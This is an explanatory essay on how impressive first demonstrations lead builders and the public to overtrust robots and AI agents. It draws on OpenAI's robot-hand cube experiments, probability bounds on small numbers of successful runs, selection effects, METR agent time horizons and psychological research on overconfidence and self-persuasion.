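# Why developers and scientists overtrust their own systems after impressive first demonstrations

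## What it means for trust to outrun evidence

People who build a system, whether a robot, a drug or a computer program, usually have to decide how far to trust it before they have much evidence. Overtrust means relying on the system more than the evidence supports. The risk is high just after a first success, when one demonstration may be nearly all the evidence and the builders are already choosing what to promise and when to release. Psychologists study the general tendency as overconfidence, and engineers and AI researchers see it when a system performs worse in use than it did in front of an audience.

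### The robot hand of 2019

In October 2019 OpenAI, the San Francisco AI company, presented a five-fingered robot hand that could solve a Rubik's cube. It had trained a neural network (a program that learns its behaviour instead of following hand-written rules) on a simulated hand, then connected it to a real one. OpenAI's announcement, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019), centred on an unedited, real-time video of one complete solve. In *Handle with care*, Smith quotes Rich Walker, whose company Shadow Robot had sold OpenAI the hand, calling the moment "pretty jaw-dropping". Specialists had good reason to be impressed. In MIT Technology Review's *A robot hand taught itself to solve a Rubik's Cube*, Dmitry Berenson, a roboticist at the University of Michigan, explained that turning the parts of the cube is much harder than rotating a solid block, which was all OpenAI's hand could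 do in 2018.

The success rates come from a separate set of runs. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, ran their best controller ten times on one scramble, drawn at random with the World Cube Association's software. To save labour, they started from a solved cube and had the hand perform the scramble, which is as hard as undoing it. The sequence took 43 steps, with 26 quarter-turns of a face and 17 flips to bring a new face to the top. A trial ended when the hand dropped the cube, spent 128 seconds on a single step, or reached 50 steps.

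Two of the ten trials completed all 43 steps, which gives the 20% success rate for a cube that needs 26 quarter-turns, as many as the hardest positions require. Six of the ten completed at least 22 steps, and from those the researchers derived a 60% success rate for an easier cube that needs 15 quarter-turns. Both percentages come from the same ten trials, and small accidents could have changed either one. One trial stopped at step 42, one short of a full solve. Two of the six that reached step 22 went no further, and one of the other four stopped at step 21.

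These runs also used a cube whose internal sensors transmitted the angles of its faces. When cameras supplied the angles instead, the rates fell to 20% for the easier cube and zero for the hardest.

### Demonstration, test, capability, reliability

The video was a demonstration, in which people show a system at work because they want an audience to see it succeed. The ten trials were a test, in which someone fixes the conditions beforehand and the system could fail. The system failed the full sequence in eight of the ten trials.

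The same project includes a demonstration that readers can easily mistake for a test. The researchers put a rubber glove on the hand, tied fingers together, covered the hand with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a plush giraffe. None of these disturbances had been part of the network's training. OpenAI presented this as robustness testing and wrote that the hand could perform most flips and turns under each disturbance. Akkaya and colleagues state that they did not quantify the experiments. Without a count of attempts and failures, the experiments are a demonstration, like the video.

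A demonstration can establish a capability, which is what a system can do at least some of the time, and one honest solve is enough to do that. Reliability is how often the system succeeds over the full range of conditions in which people will use it. Even the ten trials covered only a small part of that range, because they used one hand, one laboratory and one scramble. Conditions matter a great deal. When the researchers ran the controller from their earlier block-turning project, unchanged, on the 2019 equipment, its average fell from 18.8 consecutive successes to 4.0. They presumed that their changes to the hand and the surrounding set-up had caused the drop. Another controller averaged 42.5 successes in simulation and 2.7 on the real hand.

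Andrew Ng, founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, describes a commercial example in The Batch's *Robot Hand Works Rubik’s Cube, Self-Driving Tanks Roll Toward Battle*. He has heard the same conversation in several companies. An engineer points to an excellent score on the test data, the business owner replies that the system does not work, and the engineer points to the score again. The engineer is right about the score, but the test data covers fewer conditions than the system faces in the business.

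A run of successes can mislead in the same way as a single one. In April 2026 Sanctuary AI released a video of its robot hand turning a lettered cube to ten target positions in a row without a drop, and The Robot Report's *Sanctuary AI’s robotic hand demonstrates zero-shot in-hand manipulation* (2026) described this as evidence of robust manipulation. OpenAI's best block-turning controller in 2019 reached at least ten consecutive successes in eight of its ten trials, so any of those eight could have produced a similar video. Four of them reached the maximum of 50, but the other two trials ended after six and five successes. Sanctuary's hand is a different machine doing a different task and may be far more dependable, but ten successes in a row cannot establish that.

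The 2019 rates are out of date. Liang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *FINGR*, report about 99.0% success over 300 attempts with a single real hand, against 79.7% for the simpler controller they started from. Each attempt was only one turn of one layer, though, and the hand may regrasp the cube against a table between turns. If every turn were independent and any failure ended the sequence, 99% per turn would give 0.99²⁶, or about 77%, over 26 turns, while 79.7% per turn would give about 0.3%. A hand that can retry a failed turn will do better than this. Results for whole solves and single turns can differ widely. In Digitec's *ETH robot dog solves Rubik's Cube with its paws*, a four-legged robot in Zurich solved an oversized cube three times without help, yet in separate trials it managed a clockwise turn only ten times out of fifteen.

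### Calibration, and the impression a true video leaves

Calibration is the match between how confident people say they are and how often they are right. Claims that a well-calibrated person holds at 90% come true nine times in ten. OpenAI did well by this standard on the cube itself, giving the 60% and 20% success rates directly below the video in its announcement. But the company went much further than its data when it described the wider meaning of the result. It said, in a statement quoted in NNY360's *Robotic hand learned to solve a Rubik’s Cube*, that the technique "should allow for robustly solving any simulatable dexterous tasks". The evidence consisted of two tasks, the block and the cube, on one model of hand. The same team can be well calibrated on some kinds of claim and not on others, so it makes more sense to assess each kind separately than to assess the team as a whole.

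Many viewers came away with beliefs that neither the video nor the paper supported. A conventional program, Kociemba's algorithm, chose every move, and the network had learned only how to make the fingers carry the moves out. OpenAI had disclosed this in the announcement, but a Washington Post headline said, in effect, that the hand had learned to solve the puzzle on its own, like a human. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of AI publicity, argued in The Gradient's *An epidemic of AI misinformation* that the presentation was misleading despite the disclosure, because few viewers could have guessed at the solver, the sensors in the cube or the 20% rate. The Post later printed a correction, which Marcus suspected few people read, although he had no figures for that story.

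TechTalks' *Reinforcement learning helped robots solve Rubik's Cube* (2019) described a subtler case. OpenAI's researchers had written that children need several years to gain the dexterity to solve the cube with one hand. That may well be true, but alongside the video it implies that the robot has reached near-human dexterity.

Viewers make errors like these because they draw on their experience of people. A person who solves a cube with one hand has worked out the moves, can nearly always do it again tomorrow, and can also open a bottle. Viewers assume the same of a machine that solves the cube, even if nothing in the footage is false. The builders are less prone than the public to some of these mistakes because they know about the solver and the sensors. But they have watched the same video, and their knowledge protects them less against concluding from one success that the system works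 reliably.

### Three forms of overconfidence

Overconfidence is confidence higher than the evidence or the later record supports. High confidence is not a fault in itself, so an engineer who is 99% sure that a bridge will hold is not overconfident if it has a 99% chance of holding. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), Moore and Healy pointed out that researchers had been using the word for three different mistakes.

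Overestimation is rating one's own performance above its true level, as when a team believes its delivery robot completes nine trips in ten but it completes six. Overplacement is rating oneself too highly relative to others, as when the same team believes its robot beats every rival but half the rivals do better. Overprecision is excessive certainty about a figure, which leads people to give ranges that are too narrow. An engineer is overprecise if she gives 90% ranges for the working lives of twenty motors and eleven fail outside them. In the studies that Moore and Healy cite, people's 90% ranges contained the right answer less than half the time.

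People can overestimate their own performance without overrating themselves relative to others. Moore and Healy had 82 participants each take 18 ten-question quizzes and estimate their scores before learning them. On the hard quizzes, participants averaged 0.71 correct answers but thought they had 1.50. On the easy ones, they averaged 8.86 and thought they had 8.64. Yet they tended to think they had done worse than others on the hard quizzes and better than others on the easy ones.

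Moore and Healy's explanation requires no vanity. Someone who has just taken a quiz has a prior expectation of the score, *m*, and a vague impression of how it went, *y*. A sensible estimate lies between the two:

estimate = *w* × *m* + (1 − *w*) × *y*

The weight *w* is between zero and one and grows as the impression gets vaguer. If the quiz was harder than expected, *m* is too high and raises the estimate. People know even less about others' scores, so their estimates of those scores are even closer to *m*, and everyone else seems to have done better. The model explains little about overprecision, which Moore and Healy describe as the most persistent of the three.

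The formula suggests that a good first demonstration could do harm by raising *m*. If the tasks that follow are harder than the demonstration and the feedback on them is thin, the developers will overestimate their system even though they are reasoning sensibly from what they have. This extends the model beyond its evidence, since the participants were judging their own answers to trivia questions, not machines they had built. The extended model also implies that a team can overrate its own system and still worry that its competitors are ahead.

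### Sincere belief and deliberate exaggeration

Sincere overconfidence, the case discussed so far, is a mistaken belief. The developer says the system is ready and thinks it is. Deliberate exaggeration means making a claim one does not believe, or arranging a demonstration to convince others of something one knows is false. A staged video is the crudest form. Better tests can correct a sincere mistake, but someone who is exaggerating may already have the bad results and lack only a reason to publish them.

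In the laboratory, researchers can pay people to report their confidence honestly. Moore and Healy asked participants to assign a probability to each of the eleven possible scores on a quiz, and paid them up to two dollars per prediction using a formula that gave honest answers the highest expected payment. Developers' incentives are closer to the opposite. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, describes how plentiful money with short deadlines rewards AI researchers for exaggerating the speed and novelty of their work and for playing down doubts about reliability. Such incentives can encourage deliberate lying, but they can just as easily discourage researchers who sincerely believe in their work from examining it closely.

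The quarrel over the robot hand shows how little evidence outsiders have to judge by. The Next Web's *Why a robot that can solve Rubik's Cube one-handed has the AI community at war* reports that Marcus called OpenAI's post misleading and that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, complained of "bad faith criticism". It also quotes Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University, who found the research interesting and the press release "weapons-grade".

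In OpenAI's favour, the video was uncut, the announcement included the failure rates, and the researchers published the results of all ten trials. The title and the sweeping statement to the press count against it. *OpenAI's dexterous robotic hand*, by Liang and Kurenkov, also describes how OpenAI tended to show its work to journalists before showing it to most other researchers, so that articles came out on the day of the announcement. All this fits equally well with a company that set out to mislead without saying anything literally false, or with a proud group of roboticists who thought "solving" a cube with a hand obviously meant handling it.

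An outsider would need to know what the team privately expected before the trials, which recordings it threw away and what its members wrote to one another to tell sincere overconfidence from deliberate exaggeration. Companies seldom release any of that. People within a company may also believe different things. Those who count the failed trials may not be those who draft the press statement, so a company can publish an inflated announcement without anyone having lied.

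Deliberate cases are easier to prove when they break a rule, and benchmarks have rules of entry that promotional videos lack. Thais gives the example of the Chinese company Baidu, which cheated on ImageNet, a standard benchmark for image recognition, to support exaggerated marketing claims. Thais defines AI hype as any claim about performance or capability that lacks proper empirical or theoretical support, whatever the speaker's motive. This definition is practical for outsiders because they can check whether a claim is supported.

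## What a successful demonstration proves: the probability calculations

Elementary probability sets limits on what a series of successes can establish. The easiest case is a system that has never failed.

### Runs without a failure

Suppose a system fails on any one run with probability *p*, and the runs are independent, so that the result of one does not change the chances in the next. The chance of *n* runs without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A high failure rate makes a long clean record unlikely, and statisticians usually rule out any rate that would produce the record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that remains possible is the solution of

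(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, or *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

At 95% confidence, a single success rules out only failure rates above 95%. Ten runs without a failure rule out rates above about 26%, and a hundred rule out rates above about 3%. For a larger number of runs *n*, the limit is close to 3/*n*. Showing 99.9% reliability takes 2,995 runs without a failure, because ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) is about 2,994.2. If one run fails, the requirement rises to roughly 4,700.

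By this measure, the four-legged robot in Zurich, which solved its cube three times unaided, could have a failure rate of up to 63%. Sanctuary AI's system, which reached ten cube positions in a row, could have a failure rate of up to 26%, but that limit holds only if the company did not pick the video from several.

The "95% confidence" attached to such a bound means that a system with a true failure rate above 26% would complete ten runs without a failure less than 5% of the time. It is easily misread as a 95% chance that the true failure rate is below 26%.

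The number of successful runs required becomes dauntingly large when failures are rare and serious. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the American research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If each mile counts as one run, the formula requires about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

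Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015, also without a death. By the same formula, that record rules out only death rates above about 230 per 100 million miles, some 210 times the human rate. More common events take fewer miles to test. A fleet would need 1.6 million crash-free miles to show that its rate of reported crashes is no higher than the human rate.

The 275 million miles is a minimum, because that figure assumes no fatal crashes. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet with some fatal crashes would need to drive 8.8 billion miles to measure its death rate to within 20%. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, a test would need 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that they were safer at all. If they were 5% safer, it would need 215 billion miles.

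All these figures assume the fleet is one unchanging system, although developers constantly revise its software. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 thread on a system-safety mailing list, a safety researcher defended such calculations as a check on the best possible case. If there is too little evidence to support a claim even assuming the system never changes, the claim is certainly too optimistic.

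### One success chosen from several

Suppose now that a viewer sees one success and wants to know which of two systems produced it, one that succeeds 95% of the time or one that succeeds 30% of the time. Bayes' rule gives the answer in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence from the first system ÷ chance of the evidence from the second)

If the system made a single attempt and the viewer would have seen the result either way, the ratio is 0.95 / 0.30, or about 3.2 to 1. A viewer who began with even odds should be 76% sure that the system is the better one.

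If the makers tried ten times and showed one success, the demonstration shows only that at least one of the ten attempts worked. The better system will practically always succeed at least once. The weaker one fails all ten attempts with probability 0.7¹⁰, about 2.8%, so it succeeds at least once 97.2% of the time. The likelihood ratio falls to 1.03 to 1, and a viewer who was 50% confident that the system was the better one should now be 51% confident. This is a selection effect, the distortion that arises when people show or count only the best of several attempts.

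| Attempts behind the one success shown | Chance that the 30% system yields a success | Odds in favour of the 95% system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 3.2 to 1 |
| 2 | 51% | 2.0 to 1 |
| 3 | 66% | 1.5 to 1 |
| 5 | 83% | 1.2 to 1 |
| 10 | 97% | 1.03 to 1 |

A successful demonstration is much weaker evidence of reliability if the system had even two attempts to produce it. OpenAI's robot hand completed the full sequence in two of ten trials. With a true success rate of only 20%, a system would still succeed at least once in ten attempts 89% of the time.

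Viewers usually do not know how many attempts there were. A viewer who thinks it equally likely that the makers tried once or ten times should average the two cases, which gives odds of about 1.5 to 1 in favour of the better system. If the makers publish all ten results and all ten are successes, the odds rise to about 100,000 to 1. Making ten attempts takes the same work whether or not the makers publish every result, but nearly all the evidence comes from knowing how many succeeded.

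Knowing how many attempts failed should keep builders from overtrusting one success, but they often repair something after each failure and so have a reason to disregard the earlier ones. Sometimes they are right to do so. But if the repairs did nothing, the tenth attempt had the same chance of success as the first nine, and the team can't tell whether the repairs worked until it runs the repaired machine again.

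### The optimizer's curse

Choosing between versions of a system can also mislead developers, even when every test is fair. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, analysed decisions in which someone estimates the value of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate. Each estimate may be right on average, but the chosen option's estimate tends to be too high, because an option is more likely to come first when its value has been overestimated.

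An example from their paper, reproduced in the online reference entry *Optimizer's curse*, has three options, each with a true value of zero. The estimates scatter around zero with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of one. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so whoever picks that option can expect its true value to fall short of the estimate by 0.85.

The disappointment shrinks when the options really differ, but more slowly than the 2006 paper reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected an error in their simulation. When the true values lie one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 first reported. At three standard deviations it is only 0.07, because the truly best option is then chosen 98% of the time.

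Developers might test ten versions of an AI model on 500 questions each, when every version has a true accuracy of 50%. Chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500), or 2.24 percentage points. The highest of ten independent scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations, or about 3.4 points, above the true accuracy. If the developers report only the best score, it will therefore be about 53.4% on average. With thirty versions, the overstatement grows to about 4.6 points. A company that tests many private variants and enters only the best on a public leaderboard gains in the same way.

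The overstatement is 3.4 points if the versions' errors are independent, but all ten versions usually answer the same 500 questions. An easy set of questions raises all ten scores together, which does not help one version beat the others. If the correlation between any two scores is *r*, the overstatement is multiplied by √(1 − *r*), which reduces it to about 2.4 points at a correlation of 0.5 and 1.1 points at 0.9. An easy set can still inflate every score, but the set is equally likely to be hard, so this adds nothing to the overstatement on average.

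One remedy is to pull the winning score back towards the average of all the versions. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler and a largely overlapping paper of 2007 both did this with hierarchical Bayesian analysis. The method estimates how much the versions truly differ, and the less they differ, the further it pulls the score back. If the true accuracies in the example had a standard deviation of one point, a winner 3.4 points above the average would keep only a sixth of its lead, or about 0.6 points. Moore and Healy's model of how people estimate their own quiz scores uses the same kind of weighted average. Testing the winner again on fresh questions is simpler and doesn't require estimating how much the versions differ.

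### Success over many steps

Demonstrations tend to be short, while the work people want done is often long. The chance of success falls with every added step. A system that completes each step 99% of the time and cannot recover from a failed step will get through a ten-step demonstration about 90% of the time, but a 100-step task only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). To succeed at 95% of 100-step tasks, it would need to complete each step about 99.95% of the time.

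The same problem arises for AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. METR, a research organisation that tests such agents, measures each agent's time horizon, which is the length of task, in working time for a skilled person, that the agent completes at a stated success rate. METR times skilled people on each task, runs the agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve of the agent's success against the human time (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. An agent may finish such a task much faster than a person would, so the horizon measures difficulty, not how long the agent can work alone.

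Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for these curves. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work, its success rate falls exponentially with task length, as the number of atoms does in radioactive decay. The 50% horizon, *T*₅₀, is then the agent's half-life:

chance of success on a task of length *t* = 0.5^(*t* / *T*₅₀)

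Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The longest task it can finish with 80% probability (its 80% horizon) is ln(0.8) / ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times as long as its 50% horizon. Its 99% horizon is about a seventieth of its 50% horizon.

Measured 80% horizons are shorter still. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), the METR study that introduced the method, found them to be four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Ord cites 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, which he considered close enough to his prediction, given the noise in the data.

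In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. If the horizon were exactly 16 hours, the model would fail about half of the tasks that take two working days, so it would not be dependable for work of that length. Its 80% horizon would be a little over 5 hours if the failure rate were constant, or between 2 hours 40 minutes and 4 hours based on the ratios that Kwa and colleagues found. With a constant failure rate, it would reach 99% success only on tasks of about 14 minutes or less.

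The 16-hour figure is uncertain. METR warns that measurements above that length are unreliable with its current tasks. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* quotes METR calling them "unstable and less meaningful than at ranges with better task coverage". METR also declines to publish 99% horizons, which would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and would be sensitive to any broken task in the set.

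Ord has since dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, quotes his later conclusion that the failure rate systematically declines during a task. If so, an agent that gets through the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. Zhao replies that the curves cannot show this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same shape. Suppose the agent has a half-life of 1 hour on half of the tasks and 16 hours on the rest. It succeeds on 45% of the four-hour tasks. The squaring rule gives 20% for the eight-hour tasks, but the agent succeeds on 36%, because nearly all its successes at either length come from the easier kind. The agent seems to fail less often as it goes on, although its failure rate never changes within a task.

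Running each task several times helps to separate the two explanations. Zhao reanalysed METR's records of individual runs and found no clear evidence of a declining failure rate for any model, though the analysis depends on assumptions that cannot be tested with the data. Ord had mentioned the possibility of such a mixture in a footnote to his first paper.

### The same task, many times

A success rate of 50% could mean that an agent has an even chance on every task, or that it always solves half of them and never solves the rest. METR's results for GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, fall in between. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the remainder. One successful demonstration therefore cannot show whether an agent solves that task every time or only sometimes.

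In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 14 existing models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or refunding part of an order. A program checked the company's records after each run, and the run counted as a success only if the model had made every required change and no others. Claude Opus 5, which had the highest average, succeeded on 66.5% of single runs and completed 47.5% of the tasks in all 20 runs. If it had had the same 66.5% chance on every task, it would have completed only about 0.03% of the tasks in all 20 runs. Most of its successes must therefore come from tasks that it solves dependably.

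Such tasks account for far less of other models' averages. Kimi-K3 succeeded on 57% of single runs but completed only 18% of the tasks every time. A smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, completed 89% of the tasks at least once in 20 runs and 11% every time. Someone who ran Qwen 20 times on each task could therefore make a video of it succeeding at about nine tasks in ten without faking anything.

Other repeated trials produced similar results. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), agents attempted each task five times. They succeeded at least once on 24 tasks, but succeeded every time on only 12 of those. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) argues that researchers too often base an agent's published score on a single run.

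By the zero-failure formula, even 20 successes in 20 runs are consistent with a failure rate as high as 14% on that task, and they cover only one fixed version of it. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) varied the records and field values within each type of office task and tested whether an agent could handle ten variants in a row. Agents that worked through a fixed set of tools never did so with any of the four models tried, although they handled at least one of the ten variants for 33% to 55% of the task types.

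### Severity, and the Bayesian objection

The philosopher Deborah Mayo argues in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018) that data support a claim only if the claim has passed a test it would probably have failed if it were false. She calls this the severity principle.

The zero-failure bound is one application of severe testing. Suppose a system completes ten runs without a failure. The claim that it fails less than 26% of the time has passed a severe test, because if the claim were false, there would have been at least a 95% chance of a failure in those runs. The claim that it fails less than 10% of the time has passed a weaker test, because a system with a 10% failure rate would have had only a 65% chance of failing at least once. The ten runs hardly test the claim that it fails less than 1% of the time, because a system with a 1% failure rate would have had less than a 10% chance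 of failing at least once.

Severity also explains why a selected video is weak evidence. If a system works 30% of the time, a team that films up to ten attempts will get a successful video 97 times in 100, so the filming had almost no chance of exposing the system as unreliable. Severity depends on the whole procedure, including what the team would have done with a failure, and nobody can determine it from the footage alone.

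Bayesians, who treat the strength of a belief as a probability and revise it by Bayes' rule, object that severity ignores how plausible the claim was beforehand. The philosopher Colin Howson made this objection to Mayo. Suppose only two of 100 prototypes are reliable, and a test passes every reliable machine and 5% of unreliable ones. The two reliable machines will pass, along with about five of the 98 unreliable ones. A machine that passes therefore has only a 29% chance of being reliable, even though the test catches 95% of unreliable machines.

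Mayo answers that the share of good machines in the batch does not show how well this particular machine has stood up to testing. That will not satisfy someone who has to decide whether to install it, and where good records of similar projects exist, ignoring them is a mistake. But a new kind of system may have no such records, and the starting probability is then somebody's opinion. If it comes from the developers, it may reflect the overconfidence that the test was supposed to check. A team that starts at 20 to 1 in favour of its system can see one success picked from ten attempts and stay at about 20 to 1 without violating Bayes' rule.

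Prior confidence can also be well founded. The safety researcher on the mailing list objected that Kalra and Paddock reason as if a car's mileage were the only thing known about it. He argued that nobody would build such a vehicle without extensive precautions, so the calculation should measure how much the accident-free miles add to the confidence those precautions already justify. This approach requires fewer miles, but only if evidence supports the earlier confidence.

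### Whether the test resembles the use

The assumption of independence is the easiest to check, and it often fails. *Ten ways to fool the masses with machine learning* (Minhas, Asif and Ben-Hur, 2019) describes data sets in which several examples come from the same patient. If some of those examples are used for training and others for testing, the program is tested on patients it was trained on, and its score will be too high for new patients. A thousand such test cases may provide only as much evidence as a far smaller number of independent ones. Similarly, runs launched together on the same computers can share a fault.

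Whether the test conditions match those of use matters more than the number of trials. Suppose a delivery robot completes 1,000 trips in dry weather without a failure. The formula then gives an upper bound of 0.3% on its failure rate. If a tenth of its real trips take place in rain, and it fails on half of those, it will fail on 5% of all trips. Another 10,000 dry trips without a failure would lower the bound to 0.03%, but the robot would still fail on 5% of its real trips. Minhas and colleagues describe a program that learns to tell cats from dogs using photographs of cats by day and dogs by night. The program may be responding only to the light, but it would still score very well on more photographs from the same collection.

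Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, distinguishes statistical errors from systematic ones. Statistical errors follow a known distribution, so the formulas apply to them. Systematic errors are all the others, including those from unrepresentative data or a mistaken model of the situation. An analyst can estimate them only by making further assumptions, and Scorzato argues that no amount of data removes the need for these. For example, physicists tested Newton's laws for over two centuries before discovering conditions in which the laws fail.

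What developers already know can also make a test less representative than it seems. Scorzato points out that, strictly, researchers should not test a new design on data that appeared in any article they had read beforehand, because what they read may have shaped the design. Hardly anyone can follow that rule, since much of the field uses the same few popular data sets.

For self-driving cars, Kalra and Paddock recommended supplementing test drives with simulations and tests of particular scenarios, but they expected some uncertainty to remain. They therefore proposed pilot studies before widespread use (an early step in what developers now call staged release) and regulations that change as evidence from the road comes in.

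## Experiments on early success and confidence

Most people form an opinion of a system without first calculating what a few successes can prove. Psychologists have studied the conclusions people draw from small amounts of evidence, and training in statistics seems to improve them less than one might hope.

### The law of small numbers

Tversky and Kahneman (1971), in *Belief in the law of small numbers*, surveyed research psychologists at meetings of the Mathematical Psychology Group and the American Psychological Association. In one question, they asked the psychologists to imagine that an experiment on 20 subjects had confirmed their theory with a statistically significant result (z = 2.23, or 2.23 times the size of a typical chance fluctuation), and that they now had reason to run ten more subjects. They then asked how likely the results from those ten alone were to be significant by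 a one-tailed test.

The median answer was 85%. A defensible answer is about 48%, and only 9 of the 84 respondents gave anything between 40% and 60%.

The 48% can be approximated by assuming that the true effect is exactly as large as the observed one. The z score grows with the square root of the number of subjects, so half as many subjects should give a z of about 2.23 / √2, or 1.58. This is slightly below the 1.645 required by a one-tailed test at the usual 5% level. Chance is as likely to raise the result as to lower it, so the probability of a significant result is a little under half (47.3%). The true effect may also be larger or smaller than the observed one. If every size was equally plausible beforehand, allowing for this raises the probability only to 47.8%. If there was reason to expect little or no effect, the probability is lower still. For 85% to be right, the true effect would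 have to be about 1.7 times as large as the observed one.

Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people expect even a small sample to closely resemble the population it comes from. They called this belief the law of small numbers, after the law of large numbers, a real theorem about very large samples. They gave the example of a psychologist studying which of two toys infants prefer. When four of the first five infants choose the same toy, many psychologists would feel some confidence that the preference is real. But infants with no preference would produce a split at least that uneven three times in eight. Early runs of a machine are no more informative. A robot that works only half the time has about a 19% chance of succeeding in at least four of its first five runs.

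When Tversky and Kahneman described a doctoral student who had tested 40 animals on many variables and found one surprising result, 66 of 75 respondents advised repeating the experiment before publishing. But they recommended a median of 20 animals, which gives only slightly better than an even chance of a significant result even if the effect is as large as it first looked. Tversky and Kahneman then asked what the student should do if the repeat pointed the same way but fell short of significance. The most popular answer, from 30 respondents, was to look for an explanation of the difference between the two groups of animals, even though chance could easily have produced a difference that small.

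Researchers who find a cause for every disappointing result never notice how much results vary by chance, so they keep trusting small samples. Engineers may be even more prone to this, because when a machine fails they can nearly always blame a loose cable or an odd input.

The 1971 questions concerned imaginary data, and the respondents were conference attendees who agreed to fill in a form. The mathematical psychologists answered much like the others. In *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples*, Benjamin, Moore and Rabin (2017) offered participants money for accurate answers and still found the bias with coin flips. People overestimated how often short sequences would be balanced between heads and tails. With large samples they made the opposite error, underestimating how often the results would be close to the true proportion. If people make both errors with machines too, a team will give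 too much weight to five successful runs and too little to five hundred logged trials.

### Confidence after a little experience

*Overconfidence among beginners* (Sanchez and Dunning, 2018) tracked people's confidence as they learned. In four of its six studies, participants learned an unfamiliar task, such as diagnosing fictitious "zombie diseases" from physical symptoms. The symptoms were a helpful but imperfect guide, and participants found out after every patient whether they had been right (*Skeptics say "do your own research." It's not that simple*, co-written by Dunning, Hot Air, 2022).

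Participants started out cautious, but after only a few patients their confidence rose well above their accuracy. Sanchez and Dunning call this the "beginner's bubble". They traced it to the error-filled theories that participants had enthusiastically built from their first few cases. When later patients contradicted some of these theories, participants refined them, and confidence levelled off for a time. In the other two studies, which concerned financial literacy, people's ratings of their own knowledge surged in young adulthood, levelled off and began to rise again late in life, while their actual knowledge rose slowly and steadily.

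These results are hard to explain with Moore and Healy's model, in which people overestimate themselves because they have only a vague impression of how they did. The participants here got exact feedback after every case and still became overconfident. A developer with twenty years of engineering experience may well be a beginner at predicting how a new kind of system will behave. After three good runs she may already have a theory of why it works, and base her confidence more on that theory than on the runs.

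That is an extrapolation, because participants were judging their own diagnoses rather than a machine's output, and the bubble followed experience in general, including both right and wrong answers. These results don't show whether an unbroken run of early successes would inflate it further.

### Persuading others and oneself

Someone who presents a system to investors, customers or the press has a further reason to believe in it. People who have to argue for a position come to believe it, an effect economists call self-persuasion. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) tested this effect at student debating competitions.

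In a laboratory experiment, 288 participants took an intelligence test, and the researchers ranked each person within a random group of four. Half the participants then learned that they could earn €15 by convincing "employers", played by other participants, that they had done well. Before any interviews, everyone privately estimated the probability that they were in the top two of their group, and a payment rule rewarded honest answers. Expecting to persuade someone raised the average estimate by about four percentage points, from 57.8% to 62.0%. Both groups were overconfident, since only two people in four can be in the top two and the average should have been about 50%.

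The difference was barely significant (p = 0.049), and it is not significant without one unusually modest member of the control group. But a follow-up with 400 people found a larger difference, 60.8% against 54.4%.

The experiment also showed that confidence made persuaders more convincing to employers. Before the interviews, the researchers gave each persuader a hint about their ranking that had a one-in-four chance of being wrong, so luck made some people more confident than others who had performed equally well. Each additional percentage point of private confidence raised the employers' assessment by about 0.3 points. In the interviews, persuaders spoke a single sentence stating their probability of being in the top two. Even so, only about half of the effect came from the number they stated, and the rest came from the impression they made.

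Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) likewise found that people were more likely to overestimate their performance when they expected to persuade others. When participants could gather information about their performance, they searched in ways that tended to bring good news. The overall effect was small, estimated by Schwardmann and colleagues at about 0.65 of a correct answer on a scale up to 31.

Debaters are a harder test because they regularly argue for assigned positions and might be expected to keep some distance from them. The competitions randomly assigned 473 debaters from 58 countries to one side of each motion and gave them 15 minutes to prepare. Just before the debaters spoke, the researchers asked them how likely certain relevant claims were to be true, and paid them for accuracy. The two sides' answers differed by about 7 percentage points, with each side favouring the claims that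 helped its case. They also differed by about 6 points on how likely their side was to win in the other rooms, where their own skill could not affect the result. The researchers found no clear effect before the debate on a third measure, donations to charities connected with the motion.

Hearing the other side for an hour did not close the gaps, although the debaters could list more opposing arguments afterwards. Raising the prize for accurate answers from €5 to €50 had no clear effect either. More experienced debaters showed about half as much bias about the facts, but just as much about their side's chances. Most of the effect remained when the researchers repeated the factual questions at the end of the tournament.

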